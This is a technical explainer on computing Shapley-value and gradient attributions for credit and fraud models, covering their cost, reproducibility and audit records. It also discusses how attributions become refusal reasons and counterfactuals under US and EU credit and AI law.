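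The chance of drawing a particular subset of *s* out of *n* inputs is proportional to

> (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With 20 inputs, a given subset of one is nearly 50,000 times as likely as a given subset of ten. Very small and very large subsets are the most informative about single inputs, because they show what an input does almost by itself or with almost everything else in place.

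Two runs draw different subsets, so they can give different attributions. Suppose a run on the loan model draws only the three single fields. Income, utilisation and the late payment change the score by −5, −40 and −25 on their own. That leaves 20 of the 90 points unexplained, and the regression spreads them equally across the three fields, which gives −11.7, −46.7 and −31.7. A second run that draws only the three pairs of fields gives +1.7, −53.3 and −38.3. The applicant's income counts against her in the first run and in her favour in the second. Both sets add up to −90, so a correct total is not evidence that the sample was large enough.

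Reusing the same random seed makes the output repeatable, including its error. According to Napolitano and Cagliero, KernelSHAP also gives no indication of how many samples are enough, and its estimates have a statistical bias, which a later version, Unbiased KernelSHAP, removes. Before release, a bank can explain each of a few hundred cases with several seeds and count how often the top reasons change.

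The number of samples has to grow with the number of inputs. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja et al., 2026) tested KernelSHAP on models of physical processes such as fluid flow, where each grid point is an input. On one problem with 64 inputs, 1,024 model runs gave attributions that correlated at 0.999 with a reference calculation that took much more computation. With 1,024 inputs and 2,048 runs, the correlation was 0.05.

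The time per run matters just as much. Napolitano and Cagliero used a powerful graphics card to explain a small neural network's predictions on the credit data, and Unbiased KernelSHAP took an average of 5.8 milliseconds per case. A bank with a model like that may not need anything faster. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, used a model that needs far more computation, a large pre-trained network that reads a whole table of labelled examples before it predicts a new row. KernelSHAP took an average of 610 seconds to explain 50 cases, or about 12 seconds each.

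### Tree ensembles: TreeSHAP and its successors

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for an ensemble of decision trees without going through every subset of the inputs. The ensemble's score is the sum of the trees' outputs, so by linearity the method can explain each tree separately and add the results. Whether a case reaches a given leaf depends only on the splits along the path to it, so in a tree of depth 6, each leaf involves at most six of the 20 inputs. TreeSHAP walks down the tree once and, at every split, updates a tally of how much weight the subsets of each size carry.

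For *T* trees with *L* leaves each and depth *D*, the work for one case is proportional to T × L × D². With 500 trees of 64 leaves and depth 6, this is 500 × 64 × 36 = 1,152,000 steps. The sampling method above would need 200,000 runs through 500 trees with six questions each, or 600 million steps. These counts exclude the time each step takes, so they show only the order of magnitude.

TreeSHAP still needs a rule for unknown inputs. The most widely used version, called *path-dependent*, sends an applicant with an unknown value down both branches, weighting each by the share of training cases that took it. This needs no reference dataset, but it makes the answer depend on how the tree is arranged. Suppose one tree contains only the loan model's joint penalty. It tests whether utilisation is above 60, then whether there is a late payment, and subtracts 20 points if both are true. A second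 tree tests the same conditions in the opposite order and always gives the same output as the first. In the training data, 30% of people have utilisation above 60, 20% have a late payment and 15% have both.

| Calculation for the refused applicant | Utilisation | Late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree asks about utilisation first | −10.5 | −6.5 |
| Path-dependent, tree asks about the late payment first | −3 | −14 |
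| Interventional, either tree | −7.5 | −9.5 |

Every row adds up to −17, the difference between her penalty of 20 points and the average penalty of 3. The rows differ because of the cases where only some of her features are known. If only her utilisation is known, the first tree's expected penalty is 10 points, because half the training cases on that branch had a late payment. The second tree splits on late payments first, and only 20% of all training cases had one, so its expected penalty is 4 points.

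In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) attribute the popularity of path-dependent values to speed, and acknowledge that these values can differ between equivalent trees. This is a serious drawback for a refusal notice, because a bank could retrain its model, get exactly the same scores and find that the main reason for a refusal had changed.

The interventional version avoids this problem but needs a reference population, which adds computation. According to *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), the standard SHAP package accepts at most 100 reference cases for this calculation. The paper's algorithm, Woodelf, processes the reference population once and reuses the result for every later case. The number of preparation steps grows with 3 to the power of the tree depth, so the example ensemble needs at least 23 million. That is manageable, but at depth 16 the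 factor is 43 million for each leaf.

Other successors speed up the path-dependent version. FastTreeSHAP v2 reduces the work per case by a factor of the tree's depth, again after preparation that grows exponentially with depth. Linear TreeSHAP reduces the work by a similar amount without that preparation, but Wettenstein and colleagues report that it is prone to rounding errors. Their method, Quadrature-TreeSHAP, replaces the average over orders with an average over a probability. In the loan formula, the applicant loses 40 points for utilisation without the late payment and 60 with it. If the late payment is present with probability *p*, the expected loss is 40 + 20*p*, and averaging over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 gives 50, the Shapley value. For a tree, the corresponding expression is a polynomial, and eight well-chosen values of *p* are enough to average it to the precision of the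 computer's arithmetic.

On 12 test models, this method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU. On GPUs, it was 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as the existing GPU version. Wettenstein and colleagues merged the CPU version into XGBoost, a widely used library for tree ensembles, for the release after 3.2.0.

Whether a bank needs the faster versions depends on the size and depth of its trees. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) timed TreeSHAP on a processor with five text classifiers, which had between 24,000 and 181,000 leaves and were up to 100 levels deep. TreeSHAP took between 27 milliseconds and 1.7 seconds per case, and more than 200 milliseconds for three of the five classifiers. The example ensemble has 32,000 leaves but is only six levels deep, so TreeSHAP should run much faster on it than on a text classifier of similar size.

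### Neural networks: gradients

Attribution methods for neural networks can use gradients instead of tree branches, and software can compute the gradients for all inputs in one backward pass. Integrated Gradients typically needs about 50 such passes. DeepSHAP sends the difference between the case and the reference back through the network layer by layer. GradientSHAP, as Sarpong and Commey describe it, averages Integrated Gradients over several baselines drawn from the data, so its result depends on which baselines are drawn.

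*FW-Shapley* (Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian, 2025) reports that Integrated Gradients took 147 seconds for 1,000 images on an Nvidia GTX 1080, an older graphics card. At 147 milliseconds per image, it would use up most of the fraud detector's time. Attributions for small tables of data take far less time. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP needed about 0.02 milliseconds per case on Napolitano and Cagliero's credit data.

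Gradients can explain a model's score but not the approval or refusal made by applying a cut-off to it, because the decision's gradient is zero on either side of the cut-off and undefined at it. When Stiller and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to such yes-or-no outputs, every attribution was zero.

### Amortised explainers

An *amortised explainer* is a second model trained to output the attributions in one pass. The heavy computation happens during training, so explaining each live case takes about as much computation as a prediction. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) connects this design with production risk systems, which have to respond within milliseconds.

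The best-known example is FastSHAP, from 2022. Its training needs no correct Shapley values to copy. It first trains a *surrogate*, a copy of the original model that can handle missing inputs, and then trains the explainer to minimise

> average over cases x and subsets S of [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x) for i in S ]²

Here *v* is the surrogate's output with only the inputs in *S* known, ∅ is the empty subset and φᵢ is the explainer's attribution for input *i*. FastSHAP draws the subsets *S* from the same distribution as KernelSHAP and in effect solves KernelSHAP's regression for all cases at once.

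Suppose the half-trained explainer outputs −8 for the refused applicant's income, −46 for utilisation and −30 for the late payment. Training then draws the subset containing utilisation and the late payment, which together lower the score by 85. The explainer's values for these two features add up to −76, so the error is 9, and the training procedure adjusts the explainer to reduce the square of this error.

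Finally, FastSHAP corrects the total by dividing any remainder equally. The three outputs add up to −84 instead of −90, so each is lowered by 2, to −10, −48 and −32. This corrects the total but moves income further from its true value of −5. The training error isn't a direct measure of accuracy either, because even perfect Shapley values produce some error. For example, utilisation's true value is −50, but utilisation alone lowers the score by 40. The bank has to compare the explainer with a slow method on a sample of cases to measure its accuracy.

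The surrogate also affects what the attributions mean. It learns to predict the original model's output from the available inputs, including what they imply about the missing ones, so FastSHAP in this form approximates *conditional* Shapley values. A bank that replaces interventional KernelSHAP with it gets faster attributions, but they measure something different. The bank can keep the interventional definition by filling in missing inputs from reference cases during training, which takes longer. If the bank wants conditional values, an explainer like this may be the only practical way to show them live. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports three days of computation on a graphics card for one dataset, where an earlier method had needed 35 days of processor time.

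On Napolitano and Cagliero's credit data, FastSHAP took 0.017 milliseconds per case, over 300 times faster than Unbiased KernelSHAP. Its average distance from the reference values was 0.083, compared with 0.003 for a slow sampling method. The researchers' own method, LightningSHAP, trains one network instead of a surrogate and an explainer. It reduced the distance to 0.033 and the training time from 1,847 to 720 seconds.

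Later explainers adapt the idea to other definitions and kinds of data:

- *FW-Shapley* gives small and large subsets different weights from the usual Shapley formula. Panda and colleagues found it as fast as FastSHAP, at 1.4 milliseconds per image on the GTX 1080. It also did 27% better on a test that reveals an image's pixels in order of importance and measures how well the classifier does. These weighted values generally don't add up to the gap from the reference, which makes them awkward for a contribution chart.
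- *OperatorSHAP* accepts grids of different sizes, whereas FastSHAP needs a fixed list of inputs. On the problem where KernelSHAP's correlation fell to 0.05, OperatorSHAP reached 0.90 and Integrated Gradients 0.96. Stiller and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients took only 1.5 to 1.9 times as long where it was equally faithful, so where gradients work, the gain in speed is small.
- *GRAIL-FAST* explains predictions from signals such as heart traces. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, trained it to copy a slow method that replaces parts of a heartbeat with realistic substitutes. The time per heart trace fell from 12.55 seconds to 35 milliseconds. Faithfulness, measured as the correlation between a part's attributed importance and the effect of replacing it, fell from 0.828 to 0.776. On one set of synthetic signals the loss was much larger, from 0.872 to 0.556.

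Menadjiev and colleagues also report that the first explanation after start-up took about 1.6 seconds longer than the rest. Such delays are hard to see in averages. A live service should therefore generate an explanation for a dummy case before it accepts real ones.

Training an explainer saves computing time overall only if it handles enough cases before the next retraining. Stiller and colleagues put the minimum at between 11,000 and 370,000 explanations, depending on the problem and the method it replaces. On the credit data, training FastSHAP takes 1,847 seconds, as long as Unbiased KernelSHAP takes to explain about 320,000 applicants. A card processor could reach that number within hours, but a bank with 1,000 applications a day and a new model every month would never reach it. The bank might still train the explainer if sampling missed the deadline.

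### Models whose prediction is already a sum

Some models produce the attributions as part of the prediction. A *scorecard* assigns points to each range of each input and adds up the applicant's points. An input's contribution is the applicant's points for that input minus the reference applicant's. Without its joint penalty, the loan formula would be a scorecard with very fine ranges.

An *explainable boosting machine* learns a curve for each input from many small trees that use only that input. It can also add tables for selected pairs of inputs. After training, the software condenses the trees into lookup tables. The complete loan formula has this form, so such a model could show the applicant's result as four bars: income −5, utilisation −40, late payment −25 and "high utilisation together with a late payment" −20. The last 20 points have their own bar, so nobody has to decide how to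 divide them between utilisation and late payment. However, the model can't represent interactions that its designers left out.

*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViaSHAP, which removes this restriction. Its neural network outputs one number per input feature and adds them to get the prediction. Training minimises the prediction error together with a FastSHAP-style error on random subsets of the features. On 25 datasets, the best version had the highest average rank for predictive performance, but its lead over XGBoost and random forests was not statistically significant. Versions built from ordinary neural network layers did worse than all the competitors. All the models used default settings, so a tuned tree ensemble might do better.

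ViaSHAP's attributions add up exactly to the prediction, but how accurately they divide it among the inputs depends on training. Unlike a scorecard's points for income, which depend on income alone, ViaSHAP's number for income can depend on every input, so the network could move points from one input to another without changing the prediction. Sena and Azevedo tested this with ShapPFN, which applies the same design to a tabular foundation model. When the model was trained without the subset error, its attributions explained only 18% of the variation in KernelSHAP's values. Adding the subset error raised this to 96%, and computing attributions for 50 cases took 0.06 seconds, compared with 610 for KernelSHAP. Predictive performance matched that of a similar network without attributions (0.848 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but a stronger model of the same type reached 0.872.

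The times in the next table are averages over many cases on different machines and different data, so they only allow rough comparisons.

| Model type | Method | Exact? | Repeatable? | Measured time per case | To redo after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Unbiased KernelSHAP | No | With the same seed | 5.8 ms, 23 inputs (Intel i9-10980XE, Nvidia A6000) | Reference scores |
| Tree ensemble | TreeSHAP | Yes, for the chosen rule on missing inputs | Yes | 27–1,707 ms, very deep trees (CPU) | Any prepared tables |
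| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | Nearly, with enough steps | With the same baseline and steps | 147 ms per image (Nvidia GTX 1080) | Baseline score |
| Any | FastSHAP | No | Until the explainer changes | 0.017 ms, 23 inputs (Intel i9-10980XE, Nvidia A6000) | Surrogate and explainer |
| Any | LightningSHAP | No | Until the explainer changes | 0.006 ms, 23 inputs (same machine) | Explainer |
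| Scorecard, explainable boosting machine | The model's own terms | Yes | Yes | Part of the prediction | Nothing |
| ViaSHAP | The model's own terms | The total is, the split isn't | Yes | Part of the prediction | Nothing |

### When to compute the explanation

A bank can compute an explanation together with the prediction, just after it, or in advance. Computing both together is simplest and suits a clerk who sees the score and the reasons on one screen, but the slower of the two determines the response time. If the explanation isn't ready by the deadline, the system should show the score with a note that the reasons will follow. Stopping KernelSHAP early would also meet the deadline, but the attributions would be based on fewer samples and have a larger error, which the clerk can't see.

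Computing the explanation just after the prediction suits the fraud detector, because analysts read explanations only for flagged payments and may open them minutes later. The system can put those payments in a queue and use a slower, more accurate method. It must save the inputs and the model version when it scores a payment. Otherwise, if the bank switches from version 7 to version 8 before the explanation is computed, the system may use version 8 to explain a decision made by version 7.

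The bank can compute attributions in advance when it already has the data, as in a nightly review of existing customers' credit limits. A stored explanation is out of date as soon as the model or any input changes, so this approach does not work for an application that the clerk is still correcting at the counter.

### What to store with it

An auditor who wants to reproduce an explanation needs more than the numbers on the screen. For the refused applicant, a sufficient record would be:

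- *Model*: loan score, version 7.
- *Inputs as the model received them*: income 35, utilisation 70, late payments 1.
- *Output explained*: score in points, 530.
- *Reference*: average applicant, version 3 (income 40, utilisation 30, late payments 0), starting score 620.
- *Method*: exact Shapley values over all eight subsets, missing inputs taken from the reference; software name and version.
- *Result*: −5, −50, −35.

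When the reference is a population, the bank has to keep the actual rows, because a description like "last year's applicants" may select different people after a correction to the database. It also has to record the seed and the number of subsets for sampling methods, and the number of steps for Integrated Gradients. An amortised explainer needs its own version number, since retraining it can change the explanations even when the model hasn't changed.

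Recording the method only as "TreeSHAP" is not enough, because the path-dependent and interventional calculations can disagree. The record also needs the software version, because an update can replace the algorithm without changing the command. Quadrature-TreeSHAP, for example, uses the same XGBoost command as the method it replaces, and the separate SHAP package also calls XGBoost's code for path-dependent values. In this case the results should differ only by rounding, but without the version number an auditor can't rule out a larger change.

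The attributions take up little space. Twenty of them at four bytes each come to 80 bytes per case, or 80 megabytes for a million cases. If the bank stores them along with the settings, it can recompute a few old explanations after every software update and check that they still match.

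## Stated reasons and counterfactuals

The bank's record of the refusal lists contributions of −5 for income, −50 for utilisation and −35 for the late payment. The applicant usually gets a letter with a few *principal reasons*, the factors that did most to decide her case. The bank may add a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change in her details that would have led to approval. Either way, it has to leave out most of its calculation, and two banks with the same model can lawfully give her different explanations.

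### From contributions to reasons

To get from contributions to reasons, the bank's software takes four steps:

1. *Group related inputs.* Suppose the bank records utilisation separately for her credit card, overdraft and store card, and the contributions are −20, −18 and −12. The late payment, at −35, outranks each of them. Together they come to −50 and outrank the late payment.
2. *Drop favourable inputs.* A factor that raised her score can't be a reason for refusing her.
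3. *Rank the rest* by size and keep the first few.
4. *Put each one into words*, usually by looking up a prepared phrase such as "High use of available credit".

Grouping inputs can hide a reason as well as reveal one. Suppose a larger model gives −40 for a recent default and +38 for a long borrowing record. If the bank groups both as "credit history", the total is −2 and the default drops off the list. It is safer to group only inputs that measure the same thing, as the three utilisation figures do.

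Whether an input is favourable depends on the reference. The second step would remove her income with the all-zero reference but keep it with the average applicant as the reference.

The third step needs a stopping point. Utilisation and the late payment account for 85 of the 90 points she lost. Listing income as a third reason would be accurate, but she might wrongly conclude that a small raise would get her approved.

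The bank also has to update the prepared phrases when the model changes. If it retrains the model and adds the number of recent credit applications as an input, someone has to write a phrase for that input. Otherwise the software will omit the factor or print the closest existing phrase, and the letter will be wrong even though the attribution was correct.

### Choosing reasons under American credit law

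Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, have required an American lender that refuses credit to send the applicant specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender must do this within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for consumer finance, publishes an official interpretation of these rules, and its *Comment for 1002.9* covers the choice of reasons in some detail.

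The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe" the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car (the CFPB's example), even if the applicant wouldn't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. Regulation B doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. By the same standard, "credit utilisation" would be enough for the refused applicant, although she wouldn't learn from it whether hers was too high or too low.

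For scoring systems, the interpretation accepts two methods of selecting reasons. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average, either of all applicants or of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The next table applies both methods to the refused applicant, using the same average and just-approved applicants as before (incomes of 40 and 41, utilisation of 30 and 50, no late payments). The 20-point penalty for high utilisation together with a late payment has its own column.

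| Compared with | Income | Utilisation | Late payment | Joint penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −5 | −40 | −25 | −20 | −90 |
| Applicants who just passed | −6 | −20 | −25 | −20 | −71 |

The methods assume that each factor has its own points, as in a scorecard, and the interpretation doesn't explain how to handle a penalty that two factors share. Splitting the penalty equally, as Shapley values do, ranks utilisation first in the upper row and the late payment first in the lower one. Other splits can change the order. Utilisation comes first in the lower row if it is assigned more than 12.5 of the 20 points, and in the upper row unless it is assigned less than 2.5.

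A lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either approved method. This leaves lenders a good deal of freedom, since the two approved methods produce different first reasons for this applicant. The choice makes little difference to her, because both factors will appear in the letter and the interpretation doesn't prescribe an order. But if a model had 20 inputs and the letter had room for four reasons, the choice of method could determine which facts an applicant learns about.

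Comparing her with people who just passed is better for a refusal letter. Suppose these people typically have an income of 60 and utilisation of 70, the same utilisation as hers. A comparison with all applicants would still list utilisation first, even though her utilisation doesn't distinguish her from the people who got loans. For either group, the interpretation lets the bank calculate the averages while developing the system, so they may describe applicants from several years ago.

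Sometimes the score is only part of the decision. If the bank sends scores between 590 and 610 to a clerk, and the clerk refuses the loan, the letter must give reasons from both the score and the clerk's review. If an application passes the scoring stage and the clerk then refuses it, the reasons must come from the clerk's review. If the bank refuses an application automatically, for instance because of a bankruptcy, it must name that fact. If the bank had enough data to decide despite a blank field, it may not give "incomplete application" as the reason. A system that writes letters from attributions alone would get all of these cases wrong, so it also needs a record of how each application reached its outcome.

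A second American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender uses a credit report. If the lender used a credit score in refusing someone, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. Disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy the ECOA requirement, so an applicant may receive one list of reasons for the credit score and another for the lender's decision.

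The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied the older rules to artificial intelligence. Many lenders use a checklist of common reasons from the regulator's sample forms. The CFPB warned them against ticking the closest item when the model had relied on something else. If a lender refuses someone because the model relied on her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not meet the requirement, even if the lender believes that her profession predicts income. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of the kind of shop she used. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB had already rejected the defence that a model was too complex to explain.

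Such circulars are statements of policy and impose no legal requirements on lenders. The statute and the regulation require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, whether or not a circular remains in effect.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes them as the standard way in machine learning to help people understand a decision and change the next one. They are easy to read, and software can generate them by querying the model without access to its internals.

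The software looks for the most similar record that would have received the other decision. If *x* is the applicant's record, *x*′ an altered one and *d* a measure of the distance between them, the problem is:

> Choose x′ to minimise d(x, x′), subject to score(x′) ≥ 600

Wachter and colleagues required a counterfactual to be the closest record that would receive a different decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) points out that most current methods search by trial and error and return a record that is close but not necessarily the closest.

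Everything depends on *d*. The simplest measure adds up the changes in all fields, which makes one late payment equivalent to one percentage point of utilisation or 1,000 of income. A more sensible measure first divides each change by how much that field usually varies between applicants. Suppose this is 20 for income, 25 for utilisation and 0.5 for late payments. Three ways for the applicant to reach exactly 600 then compare as follows:

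| Change | New score | Distance, simple sum | Distance, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation from 70 to 20 | 620 − 5 + 10 − 25 = 600 | 50 | 2.0 |
| No late payment, and utilisation from 70 to 45 | 620 − 5 − 15 = 600 | 26 | 3.0 |
| Income from 35 to 105 | 620 + 65 − 40 − 25 − 20 = 600 | 70 | 3.5 |

The second change is smaller under the simple sum, but the first is smaller under the scaled one. Even under a single measure, two changes may tie. Under the simple sum, an applicant without the late payment could also reach 600 with an income of 45 and utilisation of 55, again at a distance of 26. The software would then have to choose between the two records arbitrarily.

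One way to solve the problem is to turn the condition into a penalty and minimise

> λ × (score(x′) − 600)² + d(x, x′)

where λ sets how heavily a missed target counts. With λ = 0.01 and the scaled distance, the applicant's unchanged record costs 0.01 × 70² = 49. Utilisation of 20 costs 2.0. But utilisation of 22 costs slightly less, 1.96, and gives a score of 598, which is still a refusal. The software has to raise λ and search again. With λ = 0.1 and whole percentages, it settles on 20. A bank should run every counterfactual through the real decision rule before it prints one, because a near miss looks exactly like a valid answer on the page.

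If the bank shows her only one of the three, it should probably be the first. She can lower her utilisation by paying off debt, although going from 70% to 20% may take her a long time. She can't carry out the second if the late payment really happened. If the late payment is an error in her file, the second is useful, because correcting the error would make part of the required change. The third requires her to triple her income. Researchers handle such differences by restricting the search to fields that a person can change, or by scoring each change by how hard it is to make. But the difficulty varies from person to person, so a bank can't set the scores once for everybody. It could show several options and let the applicant choose.

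A counterfactual also doesn't explain how to bring the change about, and it treats the fields as independent. If she takes on extra shifts to pay off her card and her income rises from 35 to 40, utilisation of 25 would be enough, because 620 + 5 − 25 = 600. Huang and Grote report a proposal by Karimi and colleagues to search for the easiest *action* instead of the nearest record, using a causal model of how one field affects the others. The bank would need to know those effects, and it can't necessarily learn them from its past loans.

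The calculation concerns the model that refused her. If the bank retrains it before she reapplies, the advice may no longer work.

### When reasons and counterfactuals name different inputs

A sensible refusal letter would not mention the applicant's income, even though a higher income is one of the three ways the applicant could get approved. The late payment is a principal reason for the refusal, but removing it alone would not change the decision.

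The stated reasons divide the difference between her score and a reference among the inputs, while a counterfactual is a change to her record that would move her score across the cut-off. An input can matter a great deal for one and hardly at all for the other, so the two don't contradict each other here.

The difference is clearest near the cut-off. Another applicant has an income of 39, utilisation of 25 and one late payment. He scores 620 − 1 + 5 − 25 = 599, one point too low, so the bank refuses him. His utilisation counts in his favour compared with the average applicant, so the second step above removes it from the reasons, and the bank will name the late payment in its letter. But under the scaled distance, the smallest change that would have brought approval is utilisation of 24 instead of 25. If he were told both things without an explanation, he might well think one of them was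 a mistake.

For the same reason, a counterfactual can't replace the principal reasons in an American refusal letter. "We would have approved you with utilisation of 24%" leaves out the late payment, which lowered his score the most, and lenders may not omit a principal reason. If a bank prints both, it should label them separately, for example "What lowered your score" and "What would have changed our decision".

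### European rights to an explanation

European law gives people a right to ask for an explanation, and that right can apply to the firm that calculates a credit score as well as to the lender. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* discusses a 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Banks relied so heavily on its scores that they refused almost every applicant with a low one. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Otherwise, an agency could avoid the rules by leaving the formal refusal to the bank.

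In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what the explanation must contain (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how, and handing over an algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell him how far different data would have changed the result.

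The formula alone would therefore not be enough for the refused loan applicant. The bank would come much closer to an adequate explanation by listing the three facts it used, how each affected her score, and the utilisation at which she would have qualified. The CJEU mentions this kind of counterfactual as one suitable form of explanation, but doesn't require it.

Firms often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU requires a firm that makes this claim to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access. A national law may not make it a general rule to deny access when a trade secret is at stake.

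The recast Consumer Credit Directive, which deals specifically with loans, will apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, Article 18(8) lets the consumer demand human intervention. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also state her own view and ask for a review.

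Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a broader right, which also covers areas such as hiring. It applies to decisions that are based on the output of high-risk AI systems and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for "clear and meaningful" explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, but Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* concludes that the relevant provision for credit scoring is therefore Article 18(8) of the directive.

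The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment adopted in July 2026, has made the timing of Article 86 less clear. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it postpones the obligations in Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, until 2 December 2027 for the kind of high-risk system that includes credit scoring. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, which suggests that it already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, section 1, so a company might argue that nobody can use the right until those rules apply. The question matters less to loan applicants, who can rely on the GDPR and soon on the directive.

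### Newer American rules

SB 26-189, a Colorado bill to replace the state's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, passed the senate on 7 May 2026 and the house two days later. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the version that reached the house. Under that version, the first duties begin on 1 January 2027. After an adverse decision about a loan, a job, housing or another listed matter, the organisation using the technology has 30 days to give the person affected a plain-language description of the technology's role. That person can also ask for their personal data, have factual errors corrected and request meaningful human review.

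Requiring a description of the technology's role is weaker than Regulation B's requirement to state the principal reasons. "A computer score contributed to our decision" might describe the role accurately without mentioning utilisation. The bill instructs the attorney general to clarify the requirement through rules by the same January date. It also exempts some organisations to the extent that they comply with other legal obligations.

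SR 26-2, guidance from US bank supervisors, excludes generative AI, so a bank that uses a language model to draft its refusal letters can't look to it for standards. Regulation B still applies to the letters, whether a person or a model drafts them.

### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Several of these laws aim to let people challenge decisions as well as understand them. Recourse accepts the refusal as correct and helps the applicant get a different answer next time. To *contest* the refusal is to claim that the bank should reverse it now, without any change on her part. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanations can't support such a claim. Their argument runs:

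1. To have a decision overturned, a person has to show that it was wrong by the decision-maker's own standards. In the case of a loan, either she would in fact have repaid, or people with her true details are likely enough to repay to meet the bank's threshold.
2. An explanation describes how the model responds to inputs like hers. It doesn't include the right answer, so she has to supply a belief about how a sound model would respond.
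3. If the explanation conflicts with her belief, and her belief is correct, the model makes a mistake somewhere near her case.
4. Most models make mistakes somewhere, and a mistake about a similar person is compatible with a correct decision about her.
5. The conflict therefore doesn't show that the bank should reverse her refusal.

The argument depends mainly on the third and fourth premises, which the man with 599 points illustrates. The bank would have approved an otherwise identical applicant with utilisation of 24. If two such similar people should get the same decision, the bank has made a mistake, but the mistake may be approving the other applicant rather than refusing him.

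LIME explanations, which fit a simple formula around one case, support even less. Suppose that, in the formula, asking for a larger loan *raises* someone's chances of approval. If the formula fits the model closely enough and larger loans are in fact riskier, some of the model's probabilities must be wrong. Every decision could still be right, because all of those probabilities could be on the correct side of the threshold.

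Freiesleben and colleagues make the same case against *anchors*, which are rules that nearly guarantee a particular decision for similar people. An applicant might believe that a permanent job and no debts are enough for a loan, then learn from an anchor that the model refuses almost everyone who has recently moved house. If enough people fit both descriptions, the model must be refusing some of them wrongly. This example fits the conclusion less well than the other two, because if the applicant's rule is correct and she satisfies it, the bank should have approved her. But that follows from her rule, and the anchor adds little.

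People's beliefs about sound decisions can also be mistaken. Treating a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently is justified if only the 18-year-old can legally sign a contract. Very high incomes may be associated with irregular self-employment and a greater risk of default.

Freiesleben and colleagues think that justifying a reversal takes a different kind of evidence. The simplest example is an error in the data, such as a utilisation of 7 typed as 70. If the correct figure takes the applicant past the cut-off, the bank can hardly deny that it should approve her without questioning its own model. To find such errors, she needs to be able to see the values the bank used and try others.

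They also count disagreement between equally good models. A bank that retrains its model with a different random seed may get one that is just as accurate overall but decides some cases differently. Suppose it trains 100 such models, and 30 approve the applicant while 70 refuse her. Either the 30 are wrong or the 70 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This assumes that her data are correct and the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it uses.

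This evidence seems weaker than the authors suggest. The guaranteed chance of error can never exceed 50%, and it doesn't show which group is wrong. In the example, the 70 refusals may all be correct. The disagreement is a good reason for a person to recheck the file, but by the first premise's standard it doesn't prove that the refusal was a mistake.

Finally, the applicant may have *overruling evidence*, relevant facts that the model never considered. She might show that the late payment happened while she was in hospital, or that she has savings at another bank. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, considering more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But the bank has no model that includes her hospital stay, so in practice she has to negotiate and persuade someone that the stay changes her chances of repaying.

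### The case for counterfactuals

Huang and Grote distinguish information that is enough to overturn a decision from information that is enough to trigger a review, and they use the second, lower standard. A person then needs to show only a serious possibility of error. An explanation that reveals a mistake near her case might sometimes do that, although Freiesleben and colleagues would reply that such mistakes are too common to single out any one decision.

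Their stronger reply concerns decisions that depend on something they shouldn't. One example is the statement "If you had been white, we would have offered you an interview", with everything else held the same. The dependence on race is itself the fault, whether or not the model is right about similar people, and the counterfactual shows that dependence in this person's own case. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside, so their argument doesn't rule this one out. The two papers conflict less than they first appear to, because one is about proving a prediction inaccurate and the other also covers predictions that nobody should have made in that way.

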